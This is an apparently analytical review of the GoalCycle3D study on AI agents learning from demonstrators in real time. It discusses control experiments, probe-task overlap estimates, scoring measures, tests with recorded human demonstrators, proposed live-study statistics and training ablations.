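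A more direct test would be to check the agent's first cycle after the demonstrator leaves and record its direction. The tester would put each result into one of four categories: the direction shown, the opposite direction, an unrewarded order, or no complete cycle. Because only one direction would count as a match, an agent choosing at random would match half as often, one time in six with four goals and one in 24 with five. Publishing all four counts would also show how often the agent failed to finish a cycle, which can't be seen from a percentage of correct cycles.

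### Wandering companions, swapped demonstrations and ghosts

Neither version of the study reports a test with a companion that wanders aimlessly, a demonstration taken from another task, or a display of the order with no player in it. Each of these tests would help distinguish between explanations that can produce similar scores. The table shows the behaviour to expect after the companion has left.

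| How the agent works | After one of two rewarded directions | After aimless wandering | After an unrewarded order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the order when it has company | Rewarded order, matching the direction shown half the time | Rewarded order | Rewarded order |
| Follows and retains nothing | Few complete cycles | Few complete cycles | Few complete cycles |
| Copies and retains what it saw | Direction shown | Few complete cycles | Unrewarded order shown |

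For the wandering test, a bot could walk around for 900 steps without entering any spheres and then disappear. If company alone prompts the agent to search, the agent should score better than it does in a solo run. The tester should compare mainly the second halves of the two runs, because an agent trained to follow may waste the first half trailing the bot. Zentall describes a similar problem in animal experiments, where an inactive companion may distract the observer.

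*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* contains a partial substitute for this control. The team added random noise, which the agent had never experienced in training, to the bot's movements. The agent could still identify and remember the route with up to 30% noise, and could still succeed by following the bot with up to 50%. Above 50%, the bot's behaviour was no longer usable for solving the task.

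The agent's recall declined above 30% noise, which is evidence that the bot's presence did more than prompt the agent to search. If that were all it did, the quality of the demonstration should have made little difference to how well the agent did after the bot left. This evidence is not decisive, because an erratic bot might also have disrupted the agent's search by leading it into wrong spheres.

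A swapped demonstration would keep the bot's normal movement but remove its connection to the correct order. The tester could record the bot in one game and replay the recording in another where only the rewarded order could differ. The spheres would have to be in the same places in both games, or the agent would follow the bot to empty ground. With five goals, a randomly chosen recording would still show the correct order one time in 12, and the tester should discard those cases.

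The important measurement is the order the agent follows after the bot leaves, because a low score could result from confusion as well as copying. Bhoopchand and colleagues plot a single episode in which the bot shows an incorrect route and the agent continues along it after the bot disappears. This is what copying would look like, but a swapped-demonstration test would need many episodes, with a count of how often the agent kept to the order shown and how often it switched to the rewarded one.

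To find out whether the agent needs a demonstrator, a tester could use a ghost control, a method from animal research in which the object moves without a demonstrator. In one bidirectional test, rats tended to push an overhead pole in the direction they had seen another rat push it. In a ghost version, the pole would move by itself. If rats that watched it still tended to push the pole the same way, they could have learned the direction from the pole's movement alone.

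Zentall warns that removing the demonstrator also removes any effect of having company and any effect of seeing another animal get food. The second effect is not a concern in GoalCycle3D because the agent can't sense the demonstrator's reward.

The most obvious ghost control for GoalCycle3D would light up the spheres in order. But the agent's sensors do not measure brightness, so the program would have to change the spheres' colours instead. That never happens in training and could prevent the agent from telling the spheres apart. If it failed, the tester would not know whether the agent needed a demonstrator or could not interpret the signal.

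A fairer test would move an object along the bot's route, much like Zentall's block of wood on a string, and have the sensors identify it as an obstacle. If the agent completed the cycle in the direction shown after the object disappeared, that would show it does not need another player to learn from. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the attention loss trains the network to track other players specifically and the agent has learned to go around obstacles. It might ignore or avoid the object even if it could have learned the order from it.

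## Trying new goal orders and new worlds

An agent could match the bot's direction in every trial by using the bot's first few moves to choose among routes memorised in training. Held-out tasks guard against this, because no memorised route fits an arrangement of spheres the agent has never seen.

### Keeping the probe tasks apart from training

Bhoopchand and colleagues compare this to the usual machine learning practice of training a model on one set of data and testing it on another. They picked the probe tasks by hand to cover a representative range of colours and path shapes, without regard to how well the agent did on them. Each task has four or five goals, in either an empty world or a complex one with obstacles. The demonstrator is always a replayed recording of a person.

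The team saved copies of the network throughout training and ran each one on the probes, but never used the results to update the weights. This stops the network from memorising the probes, but gives less protection against the researchers gradually fitting their method to a fixed set of tasks whose scores they could see. The later tests on newly generated games and worlds are less exposed to this problem. The team also chose which copy to analyse by its training results rather than its probe results.

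The same program generates the training and probe tasks. It starts from a random seed, a number that determines all of its random choices, so the same seed and settings always produce the same task. Bhoopchand and colleagues used different seeds for training and evaluation. Two different seeds can still produce the same task, but the team argues in the supplement that this is very unlikely.

The team estimated how many five-goal games are possible in flat, empty worlds 32 metres across. Spheres in these worlds are six metres wide, so the team used a grid of 25 six-metre squares, with at most one sphere in each. There are 53,130 ways to choose five of the 25 squares and 56 ways to choose five of the eight colours, which gives about 3 million combinations. Training used at most 50 of these combinations, and evaluation used 12. With obstacles, the same method gives about 9 × 10²² possible tasks,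 compared with 2,500 in training.

The team does not calculate the probability that an evaluation task matches a training task, but these counts allow an estimate. Comparing 12 evaluation tasks with 50 training tasks gives 600 pairs, so the chance of any match is about 600 in 3 million, or one in 5,000. This estimate is too high because it ignores which sphere has which colour and which order earns reward. There are 120 ways to assign five colours to five spheres and 12 possible rewarded orders, if the two directions of a cycle count as one. Including these factors lowers the chance of a complete match to about one in 7 million.

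However, the calculation may not apply to all the probes. The published article gives the width of the empty probe worlds as 20 metres and that of the complex ones as 32. The supplement gives 32 metres for all of them, and on that basis classes every probe as outside the range of training. If the article is correct, the empty five-goal probe worlds are the same size as those the best agent trained in for roughly its first 100 hours.

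The same calculation for 20-metre worlds is somewhat reassuring. The spheres are 4.5 metres wide, so the grid has 16 squares and the spheres can be placed in 4,368 ways. Counting colours and orders, there are about 350 million possible tasks. At four million steps an hour, 100 hours is about 220,000 episodes. Even if every episode had a different layout, the chance that any of them matched any of 12 probes would be below 1%.

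Probes that don't exactly repeat the training tasks can still closely resemble them. On the team's 25-square grid, about one in 526 pairs of layouts shares at least four of five sphere positions, so 600 pairs would contain about one such near match. But a stored route through nearly the same squares would help only if the same order were also correct.

### What counts as a new order

Five goals can be visited in only 24 different cycles, counting the two directions separately. This number comes from the formula (n − 1)!, not from the study, but it limits how new an order can be. If the colours matter too, with five chosen from eight, there are 1,344 possible cycles. The best agent trained on five-goal games for more than 600,000 episodes, long enough to encounter each of these many times.

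A five-goal probe is therefore new in how it combines order, colours and positions. Even an agent familiar with all the possible orders needs a demonstration to find out which one applies. But it only has to identify one of 24 orders, all of a type it has practised, which is a narrower ability than learning an unfamiliar type of task.

Games with four and six goals are new in a stronger sense, because the best agent trained only on games with five. A four-goal game has six possible cycles and a six-goal game has 120, none of which the agent had to complete in training. If it had learned to return to its starting sphere after exactly five moves, it would fail in both. Six-goal games also require it to remember a longer sequence than any it needed in training.

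### The normalised score

For its wider tests, the team used a simpler measure than CT, called the normalised score. It requires only the half run, in which the bot leaves after 900 steps, and equals the agent's score over all 1,800 steps divided by the bot's score over the first 900.

In the notation used for CT, the normalised score is f + r, the agent's rate of scoring with the bot present plus its rate after the bot has left. If the bot earns 10 points before it leaves, and the agent earns 9 in that time and 6 afterwards, the agent's normalised score is 1.5. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 1, and one that also remembers perfectly scores 2. The score can slightly exceed 2 because the bot is not perfectly efficient.

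Unlike CT, this measure gives following and recall equal weight. But it does not subtract a solo score, so an agent that quickly found the order by itself could also score close to 2. A total of 1 is also ambiguous, since an agent that followed at half the bot's pace and then kept to that pace would get it too.

The team's interpretation of a score of 1 also assumes that an agent with no memory earns nothing after the bot leaves. Suppose it keeps visiting spheres at random, at the bot's pace, without ever turning straight back. In a four-goal game, it has two spheres to choose from each time, and one is correct after a correct move, while both are correct after a mistake. In the long run, a third of its visits are mistakes, so it gains an average of a third of a point per visit. With five goals, half its visits are mistakes and it gains nothing on average. With six, three in five are mistakes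 and it loses an average of a fifth of a point per visit.

The table compares these values, which do not come from the study, with the results that Bhoopchand and colleagues report for different games.

| Game | Possible cycles | Score for perfect following, then random visits | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals | 6 | 1.33 | Strong memory |
| Five goals | 24 | 1.00 | Perfect memory |
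| Six goals, path does not cross itself | 120 | 0.80 | Strong memory |
| Six goals, path crosses itself many times | 120 | 0.80 | Perfect following, incomplete memory |

A score of 1.3 would therefore be weak evidence of memory in a four-goal game but good evidence in a six-goal game. The best agent probably gained less from random visits than the 33% that constant random visiting would earn on the four-goal probes, because its solo score on them was at most about 15%.

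### Longer orders and tangled paths

The team ran these tests in flat, empty worlds and averaged the results over 20 seeds. It varied both the number of goals and the number of crossings, meaning how many times the shortest path round the goals crosses itself. If four goals are at the corners of a square, a path round the edge has no crossings, while a path that uses both diagonals has one. During training, the program balanced the path shapes so the agent did not practise mainly the most common ones.

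The agent's memory was perfect in five-goal games for every number of crossings, so it had not just learned to walk round the outside. The four-goal result shows that it could also adapt to a shorter cycle than any it had practised.

The results with six goals are less clear. When the spheres lie roughly in a ring, an agent can complete an uncrossed cycle by continuing round the ring in the direction the bot took, without remembering six separate items. This method doesn't work for paths with many crossings, and the agent's memory was insufficient for those. Its success with uncrossed paths may therefore depend partly on their simple shape.

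Paths with more crossings also tend to be longer, so the agent sees fewer complete cycles in 900 steps. A tester could separate the effect of crossings from the effect of seeing fewer cycles by spacing the spheres so that crossed and uncrossed paths are equally long, or by letting the bot complete the same number of cycles in each game.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* attributes the weakness to a lack of variety in training. ADR varied the worlds and the bot's behaviour but not the number of goals. An obvious next test is to train an agent on games with four, five and six goals, then try it on seven.

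### Larger, rougher and more crowded worlds

To test the agent in different worlds, the team used five-goal games and varied the terrain and obstacles. It also tried values up to about 20% beyond the range that the best agent had met in training:

| Setting | Range in training | Tested outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| World size, in metres | 20–26 | 18–19 and 26–31 |
| Low obstacles per square metre | 0.0001–0.0024 | 0 and 0.0025–0.003 |
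| Tall obstacles per square metre | 0–0.0255 | 0.026–0.031 |
| Height of bumps (program setting) | 0–3.4 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Frequency of bumps (program setting) | 0.01–0.1 | 0–0.008 and 0.102–0.12 |
| Bot speed (program setting) | 9.0–13.7 | 7.2–8.6 and 13.8–16.4 |

The tests extend the training range only modestly. In a world 24 metres across, the highest density of tall obstacles works out to about 15 obstacles in training and about 18 in the tests. Success outside the training range therefore shows only that the agent can cope with slightly harder versions of familiar worlds.

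Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent followed and remembered in most settings, including some outside the training range. They plot averages over 50 seeds with 95% confidence intervals. These tests all used one trained agent, so the seeds presumably varied the tasks. If so, the intervals show the uncertainty from testing a limited number of tasks, but not how much the results would differ if the team retrained the agent.

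In the published tests, the team changed one setting at a time and kept the others at their lowest training values. This helps to isolate the effect of each setting but provides little evidence about worlds that are difficult in several ways at once. The preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, includes a harder test that the published article leaves out. The team combined the settings into a scale of terrain complexity and a scale of obstacle complexity, each running from 0 to 1, and tested the agent on combinations of the two. The agent's performance dropped as both increased. When both were above 0.8, outside the training range, the normalised score fell below 1.

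The preprint also varied one setting at a time, holding the others at their average training values. Scores declined gradually as the worlds became larger or bumpier, with world size having the most noticeable effect. Adding obstacles made little difference until their density was well outside the training range.

The team suggests that larger worlds may require more training, a larger memory and a longer recurrent unroll. The unroll is the stretch of experience over which the training algorithm can connect an event to its later consequences, and it was 800 steps long for this agent. A complete cycle takes longer in a larger world, so the agent has to retain information for longer.

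The agent's sparse vision is another possible explanation. Its sensor has 14 rays in each horizontal circle, about 26 degrees apart. At a distance of 20 metres, neighbouring rays are about nine metres apart, far enough to miss a six-metre sphere or the demonstrator. The agent can fill in some of the gaps by turning and moving, but in a larger world it may lose track of the demonstrator more often, and more memory would not solve that problem.

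### Faster and slower bots

The preprint also reports tests that varied the bot's speed and how often it disappeared during the first 900 steps. The agent consistently remembered the route across a range of speeds and disappearance rates. When the bot disappeared most often, it was visible for an average of about 38 steps at a time and then hidden for about as long. It probably needed longer than that to get from one sphere to the next, so the agent had to piece the order together from fragments of the route.

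For these tests, the team divided every score by that of a bot with a speed setting of 13, whatever the demonstrator's speed. A bot with a speed setting of 7.2 covers about 55% as much ground, so an agent that stayed right behind it would score about 0.55 before the bot left. If the agent then went at full pace, it would finish with about 1.55, even though it had followed and remembered perfectly. A lower score with a slow bot therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has a worse memory.

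### How to read a failure

A low total can have several causes, and a tester can distinguish them by scoring the two halves of the episode separately and recording which spheres the agent enters:

| Problem | With the demonstrator present | After the demonstrator leaves | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets the order | Normal score | Sharp drop | Wrong spheres, or none |
| The agent loses the demonstrator | Low score | Low score | Long distance from the demonstrator |
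| The agent moves badly | Low score | Similarly low score | Correct order, but long gaps between spheres |

In the most complex worlds, the team attributes the score below 1 to memory and reports that the agent could still follow almost perfectly. The total score alone could not establish this, because an agent that remembered the order perfectly but kept getting stuck on obstacles might earn 0.45 in each half and finish with 0.9.

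The causes can also combine. An agent that struggles to cross rough ground may fall behind, lose sight of the demonstrator and never see the whole order. A tester could estimate how much of a low score comes from movement alone by placing a single sphere in the same world and timing how long the agent takes to reach it. The tester could also demonstrate the order in an easy world, then add the obstacles when the demonstrator leaves. If the agent did well in that test but badly when the obstacles were present from the start, the problem would probably be seeing or keeping up with the demonstrator rather than remembering the order.

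### What navigation tasks leave untested

The worlds vary in many ways, but the task is always to visit visible places in a repeating order. Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that this task represents a larger class of tasks involving repeated sequences of choices, such as cooking and finding one's way. They expect similar methods to work on other tasks in this class, but did not test them on any. They acknowledge that the method requires a visible expert, a way to hide the expert during training and a program that can generate many different tasks.

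They also list several "silent assumptions" of the method. One is that the agent can easily find a first reward. In GoalCycle3D, the first sphere an agent enters always earns a point, whereas someone following a recipe may have to complete a dozen steps before there is anything to taste. The task also requires no fine motor control. An agent that knows where to go next has learned most of what the task requires, but a robot that knows a carrot needs chopping still has to handle the knife.

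Another assumption is that all the goals are visible. Obstacles can block the agent's view of a sphere, but the agent only has to move to see it again. It never has to open a cupboard or remember an object that nothing in view indicates. The episodes are also fairly short, so the tests do not show whether an agent could learn from a demonstration that takes an hour.

The game also has no irreversible actions. An agent that visits a wrong sphere loses one point and can carry on immediately. The bot repeats its route, so an agent that misses part of the first cycle can often see it in the next. A person showing a robot how to cut a piece of cloth may be able to demonstrate only once, and the robot may have only one attempt. A version of the game in which each sphere disappeared after its first visit would better test whether agents can learn under these conditions.

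Finally, the rewarded order stays the same throughout an episode. A person may want to correct an agent or show it a different task, so the agent must be able to replace what it has learned as well as retain it. To test this, the program could change the order halfway through an episode and bring the demonstrator back to show the new one. The tester would then hide the demonstrator again and record which order the agent follows.

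## Replacing the bot with a human demonstrator

The claim about GoalCycle3D concerns human demonstrators, but the bot gave the demonstrations in most of the tests described so far. Bhoopchand and colleagues used human demonstrations, all of them recorded, only to measure CT on the probe tasks and in one half of the recall test.

### How the team recorded a person

One member of the study team, who knew the correct order in advance as the bot does, recorded themselves playing each probe task alone. The program later replayed their movements as the demonstrator's while the agent played in the same world. The team calls this a "human proxy".

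Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the human controls in the supplement. People move with a keyboard and see the world through a 640-by-480-pixel first-person camera, as in an ordinary computer game. Each control has only three settings, such as forwards, backwards or neither, whereas the agent can choose any value in between. The camera covers only about 100 degrees from side to side, roughly the central 4 by 4 rays of the agent's 14 by 14 grid, so a person often has to turn to find the next sphere.

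Before replaying a recording, the team switched off the recorded player's collision mesh, the invisible shell that makes players bump into each other. The agent therefore could not block the recorded player or push it off course.

Recordings give every agent and every saved copy of the network exactly the same demonstration, so a difference in score can't be due to the demonstrator playing better or worse. The team also says that measuring learning from live people throughout training would have been infeasible. The demonstrator appears in two of the three runs that make up CT, so a single check on 12 tasks would require a person to play 24 episodes. The team repeated these checks at regular intervals and ran the training ten times for most of the agents it compared.

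### No sign of live play

The practical reason applies to training the agent but not to testing the finished agent, which would have needed far fewer episodes. The simulation could accept human players and waited for every connected player to act before moving to the next step. A live test therefore seems to have been technically possible, but neither version of the study describes one.

The supplementary movies do not establish that a human demonstrated live. Nine of the 31 accompany the description of the human recordings. Another shows the agent remembering a human demonstration in an episode of 1,800 steps. In stills from this movie, the agent finds the human player in a world with uneven ground and obstacles, follows the player through the spheres and repeats the route after the player disappears. The captions do not mention live play, and the recall test that this movie illustrates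 used recorded movements.

The tests in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* used human data recorded in advance, but DeepMind's summaries are easy to misread on this point. In a caption on the paper's web page, DeepMind writes that the agent imitates and remembers demonstrations by both bots and humans. The abstract of the published article includes the phrase "real-time imitation of a human". "Real-time" means that the agent adapts during the episode, not that a person was playing at the time. The phrase "without human data" in the title applies only to the training.

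### The scores with a recorded person

The main numerical result with a human demonstrator is a CT of 0.85 on four-goal probe tasks in empty worlds. It comes from a single training run that the team considered representative, and it averages very few demonstrations. The team mentions 12 probe tasks in three groups in the supplement and provides nine movies of them. If the groups are about equal in size, the figure rests on three or four recordings. Four tasks with CTs of 1, 1, 1 and 0.4 would also average 0.85.

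The figure leaves a wide range of possibilities for how well the agent remembered what the person did. If the solo score is zero, CT reduces to 0.75f + 0.25r, and a value of 0.85 means that r = 3.4 − 3f, with both rates given as fractions of the person's:

| Rate while the person is present (f) | Rate after the person leaves (r) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 |
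| 0.80 | 1.00 |

An agent could keep up with the person perfectly and then lose 60% of its pace once alone, or it could lag at first and then match the person's full pace alone. Some lag is likely because the agent has to find the person at the start of the episode, so its recall was probably better than the minimum of 0.4. A small solo score would also imply better recall. A solo score equal to 5% of the person's score would raise every value of r in the table by 0.2, although the last value would then require the agent to outpace the person.

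CT was lower on the five-goal tasks, even though the agent had trained only on games with five goals. The team attributes this to a drop in performance in larger worlds. But with the bot, the agent remembered five-goal games perfectly in flat, empty worlds 23 metres across. The human recordings may therefore have contributed to the lower CT, but the two tests used different measures and possibly different world sizes, so we can't tell from them how much the change of demonstrator mattered.

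*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* contains another hint that learning from the recorded person was harder. In a training run where ADR varied only world size, CT stayed lower on the probe tasks than on the training tasks, even after the training worlds became larger than the probe worlds. The team thinks this was probably due to other differences between the two sets of tasks, such as the probes' use of recorded human demonstrations. Running the bot on the same probe tasks and comparing CT would have directly measured the effect of switching to a human.

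The recall test is closer to a fair comparison because it used both kinds of demonstrator in the same worlds. The agent continued to solve the task after either demonstrator had left. The team plots the results for the bot and the person side by side, but does not say in the text whether the agent remembered one's demonstration better than the other's.

Most of the other evidence comes from the bot alone:

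| Test | Demonstrator |
|---|---|
| CT on the probe tasks | Recorded person |
| Recall over ten trials | Bot and recorded person |
| Two-option test | Bot |
| Different numbers of goals, terrain and obstacles | Bot |
| Changes in speed, visibility and noise | Bot |
| Incorrect demonstration | Bot |

The recordings provide good evidence that the agent can benefit from one person's movements and retain some of that benefit. But the finding that it always chose the direction shown comes only from tests with the bot. The team could easily have extended the two-option test by having the person record each task in both directions. In a flat, empty world, playing one recording backwards might even have been enough, because the agent's sensors seem to detect where the demonstrator is but not which way it is facing.

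### What changed when a person replaced the bot

The agent's sensor gives a bot and a person the same label, and both control the same type of body. The agent therefore can't directly tell whether it is watching a person, although it may detect a difference in how the demonstrator moves.

This is an inference from the sensor's description, and the team did not test it. If it is right, the results show that an ability learned from a bot's movements also works with human movements. They do not show that the agent can recognise a person by sight, understand speech or gestures, or work out what someone intends.

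The human demonstrator's movements differed from the bot's. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the person took a few seconds to get their bearings and did not follow exactly the same path on each cycle. An agent that could learn only from identical repetitions of a route would have struggled with these recordings, so success with them is evidence of flexibility.

But this was a fairly easy test. The team describes the person's movements as always goal-directed and near-optimal, and the agent had already trained with bots that moved at different speeds and kept disappearing and returning. The agent could also remember a route when random noise made the bot's movements somewhat erratic. A skilled player who knows the route and goes from one sphere to the next may be no harder to follow than some of these bots.

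A less prepared person might stop to think, brush against the wrong sphere or explore before starting the demonstration. Someone who had to discover the order would spend part of the episode making mistakes. The recordings show how a person moves, but with little of the uncertainty that makes human behaviour hard to interpret.

The shared body also removes the difficulty a household robot would face in picking out a cook in a camera image and then working out how its own arm could do what the cook's hand had just done. In GoalCycle3D, the person, the bot and the agent can all perform the same basic movements, and the agent mainly needs to know where the demonstrator goes.

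### What a recording cannot do

A recorded player can't respond to the agent. It leaves on schedule, whether or not the agent has learned the order. It also doesn't wait when the agent gets stuck, go back when the agent misses a sphere, or repeat a part of the route that the agent got wrong. Human teachers routinely do these things, so tests with recordings may underestimate how well an agent can learn from a live person.

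They may also overestimate it. The training bot visits the spheres in the rewarded order and does not teach, so a demonstrator that adapts to the agent would be unfamiliar. If a person stops to let the agent catch up, an agent that has learned to stay close to a moving demonstrator might stop too, and neither would move. If the person goes back to fetch the agent, they may pass through a sphere out of turn, and the agent may copy the detour as part of the route.

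A person might also correct the agent by demonstrating the order, leaving, and returning to show it again after seeing the agent make a mistake. The agent has some relevant practice because the bot often disappeared and returned during training. But the bot returned at random, so its return did not signal a mistake. To use a correction well, the agent would have to replace the faulty part of its memory and keep the rest. A tester could measure this by comparing the agent's errors after the first demonstration with its errors after the second.

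Live teaching could be easier in the game than elsewhere because human players can see the agent's score on screen, so they would know immediately when the agent had entered a wrong sphere. Someone teaching a robot to cook has no such display and might not notice a mistake until much later. A live test should therefore include some sessions with the scores hidden.

In live play, there is also a risk that a person who can see the agent could guide it from one sphere to the next by reacting to its position. The agent would score well, but the score would partly reflect the person's skill at leading it. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof in the early 20th century, was similarly responding to unintended cues from the people asking the questions. A recording can't guide the agent this way because it contains no reactions to the agent. In a live test, the best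 protection is to measure what the agent does after the person leaves.

### Other agents that have played with people

An agent trained without human data can still work with people. Bhoopchand and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which such agents performed well with human players.

In *Collaborating with humans without human data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. It trained with artificial agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves. These partners included versions saved earlier in their training, so the agent practiced with both less skilled and good partners. After training, it cooperated well with people at the same task.

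The Overcooked agent has to coordinate with a new partner, but it already knows the task. In GoalCycle3D, the task changes, and the agent has to watch the demonstrator to find out what to do. The Overcooked project is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar human partners, while GoalCycle3D is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The Overcooked training method is still relevant, because the GoalCycle3D agent trained with bots that varied in speed and visibility but not widely in skill.

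The other project is closer to human guidance. In *Learning to interactively learn and assist* (2020), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained an assistant to work out which of two types of object another player wanted and then help that player. The assistant performed well with people in simple grid worlds.

However, the assistant had to learn much less from the person. A guess between two types of object would be right half the time, compared with one time in 12 for a five-goal cycle. Bhoopchand and colleagues also note that Woodward and colleagues did not show that their agent could remember what it had learned within an episode or transfer the ability across tasks. Neither project therefore shows whether an agent can learn a long sequence from an unfamiliar person and repeat it alone, which live tests of GoalCycle3D would address.

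### Designing a study with live demonstrators

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that one player from their own team is not enough to support statistical claims about people in general. A better study would recruit demonstrators who had no connection to the team and did not know how the agent worked. Each person would practise the controls, learn the correct order for a task and then demonstrate it live. The same agent, with the same fixed weights, would also attempt each task under several other conditions:

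| Demonstrator | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Measures the agent's solo score |
| Bot | Shows how well the agent learns from the kind of demonstrator it trained with |
| Live person | Measures the ability in question |
| Recording of the live session | Shows whether the person's reactions made a difference |
| Recording of the same person playing alone | Separates the person's normal movements from their attempts to teach |

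After the live session, the tester would reset the agent's memory and show it a recording of the movements the person made in response to its first attempt. Psychologists call this a yoked control. If the agent learned more in the live session than from the recording, the person's reactions probably helped. The recording may contain pauses and detours that suited only the first attempt, so the tester should also compare this recording with one the person made alone.

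Each condition should use tasks of similar difficulty, and the tester should vary their order because people are likely to improve with practice. In some sessions the person should leave at a fixed time, which makes the results easy to compare, and in others the person should decide when to leave. If people often left before the agent could continue alone, that would show they had trouble judging what the agent had learned, even if its memory was good.

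Differences between people's scores can distort CT. Suppose the agent scores 2 points alone and can score 20 in an episode once it knows the order, but a slow demonstrator scores 10. If the agent follows this person perfectly, f is 1. After the person leaves, it can double its pace, so r is 2. Its solo score, as a fraction of the person's, is 0.2. CT is then 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.2, or 1.05, which is above the value meant to indicate perfect following and recall. The study should therefore publish the points as well as CT, and check the agent's first cycle after the person leaves.

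### How many people would be enough?

The number of people matters more than the number of episodes. Suppose 20 people each give ten demonstrations. The 200 results are not independent, because someone who moves in a way that confuses the agent will probably confuse it repeatedly. A standard way to approximate the equivalent number of independent episodes is to divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. ρ is 0 if they are no more similar than different people's results, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 5.5 and the 200 episodes provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 20.

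The simplest solution is to give each person a single result. The researchers could decide in advance, for example, that a demonstrator has failed if the agent reproduces the order shown in fewer than half of that person's episodes. They could then estimate how often the method would fail with new people.

Suppose none of the 20 demonstrators fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^20. It falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. The study would therefore still be compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, or one person in seven, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. The same calculation gives these limits for other numbers of people:

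| Demonstrators, with no failures | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Success with one demonstrator rules out almost nothing about people in general, even if researchers choose that person at random. The GoalCycle3D demonstrator was a member of the study team, which makes the result even weaker evidence about other people. More recordings from the same person would improve the estimate of how well the agent learns from that person, but would not lower the 95% limit.

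One failure among the 20 would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%. Researchers should then examine what that person did differently, since a habit such as pausing at each sphere might be easy to add to the bot's behaviour in training. They would need new demonstrators to test the retrained agent, because success with the same person would not show that it worked for others.

These limits also apply only to people similar to those in the study. Testing twenty students who regularly play computer games would reveal little about how the agent would do with someone who had never used a keyboard to move through a simulated world. To make a claim about both groups, the researchers need enough people from each to calculate separate limits. With no failures, twenty people from each group would give a limit of 14% per group, while ten from each would give about 26%.

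## Removing parts of the training to see what the learning depends on

The tests described so far leave the trained agent unchanged. An ablation removes one part of the agent or its training to see what depends on it. Retraining the agent without that part shows what it needs in order to develop the ability being tested. Researchers can also alter a finished agent, or the information that reaches it, to find out what the agent uses.

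Removing something from training can give a different answer from removing it from the finished agent. In GoalCycle3D, the agent needs the attention loss to learn, but the finished agent runs without it. Conversely, a finished agent might rely on the colours of the spheres even though an agent trained without colour vision could have learned to rely on their positions.

Hiding the bot during a test, or adding noise to its movements, changes the inputs to an agent that has already been trained. Bhoopchand and colleagues had to train new agents to find out what an agent needs in order to learn.

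### Six retrained agents

The team removed one component at a time and trained each resulting agent ten times, with different random seeds for the network's starting weights and for the tasks. Bhoopchand and colleagues report averages over the ten runs:

| Change to the training | Training worlds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | Small, nearly empty | Score of zero |
| No memory | Small, nearly empty | Score of zero |
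| No attention loss | Small, nearly empty | Score of zero |
| No expert dropout (bot always visible) | Small, nearly empty | Earns points sooner, but lower CT |
| Random mixture of easy and hard worlds instead of ADR | Full range of difficulty | About half the CT of the full agent |
| Hardest worlds from the start instead of ADR | Complex | Hardly learns |

The first four rows of the table compare agents with MEDAL, which trained without ADR on five-goal games in worlds 20 metres across, with no tall obstacles and very few low ones. The last two rows compare agents with MEDAL-ADR, the team's best agent. According to *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the team chose the easier setting for the first group to give the weakened agents a better chance to show what they could do. The published article also uses the name MEDAL for the agent in the last row, which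 is different from the successful agent in the small worlds.

The team therefore never removed memory, the expert, dropout or the attention loss from its best agent. That agent probably still needed all four, because its curriculum started in worlds of the same size and obstacle density, and an agent that scored zero or could only follow would never have moved beyond those worlds.

### Why an agent learns to avoid the spheres when alone

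Agents that trained without the bot learned to stay away from the spheres, largely because of the scoring rules. In a five-goal game, an agent that visits spheres at random gains nothing on average after its first point, and a random guess at the whole cycle is right only one time in 12. The training algorithm tries random variations on the agent's movements, which are unlikely to produce a systematic search for the right order.

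Removing the expert bot in this ablation also removes dropout and the attention loss, because there is no bot to hide and no position to predict. Agents trained without the attention loss scored zero even with the bot present, so the lack of that loss could also have caused the failure here.

Ndousse and colleagues found a similar result in the original GoalCycle, which they ran on a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles. Agents gained 1 point for a correct tile and lost 1.5 for a wrong one. After the first tile, one of the other two was correct, so guessing lost them 0.25 points on average. Every agent that trained alone learned to collect the guaranteed point for its first tile and then stop.

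However, Ndousse and colleagues also trained skilled players for the same game without a demonstrator, by starting with a low penalty and gradually raising it. An expert is therefore not the only way to get an agent past the stage where the penalties from exploring outweigh the rewards. Bhoopchand and colleagues do not report training a solo agent with a rising penalty, so their result shows that the expert was necessary under fixed rules, but a solo agent might still have learned the game under a rising penalty.

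When Ndousse and colleagues removed the penalty for mistakes, agents did not learn to rely on others, presumably because they could find the order by themselves without losing much. The penalty is therefore part of what makes social learning worthwhile, although it is not one of the ingredients that MEDAL-ADR stands for.

Hidden information is another such condition, which Bhoopchand and colleagues support with a short proof instead of an experiment. The proof assumes that an agent can observe everything that affects its reward, including the correct order, and stores a separate value for every possible situation. The expert's behaviour doesn't change the agent's reward, so watching the expert adds no useful information to the rest of the observation, and reward gives the agent no reason to learn from the expert. The proof doesn't apply to GoalCycle3D, where the agent can't see the order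 and its network has to treat many similar situations alike.

### Why seeing an expert is not enough

It is less obvious why an agent should score zero with an expert in full view. Ndousse and colleagues explain this with a game in which a player must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and earns nothing until it gets there. An expert opens the door while a novice watches. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the novice's weights then change in proportion to

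Σ R(t) × ∇ log π(a(t) | s(t))

Here π(a(t) | s(t)) is the probability that the novice takes action a(t) in situation s(t), and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely. R(t) is the reward the novice collects from then on. If the novice never reaches the goal, every R(t) is zero, so the sum is zero and the weights do not change, even though the novice has seen something useful.

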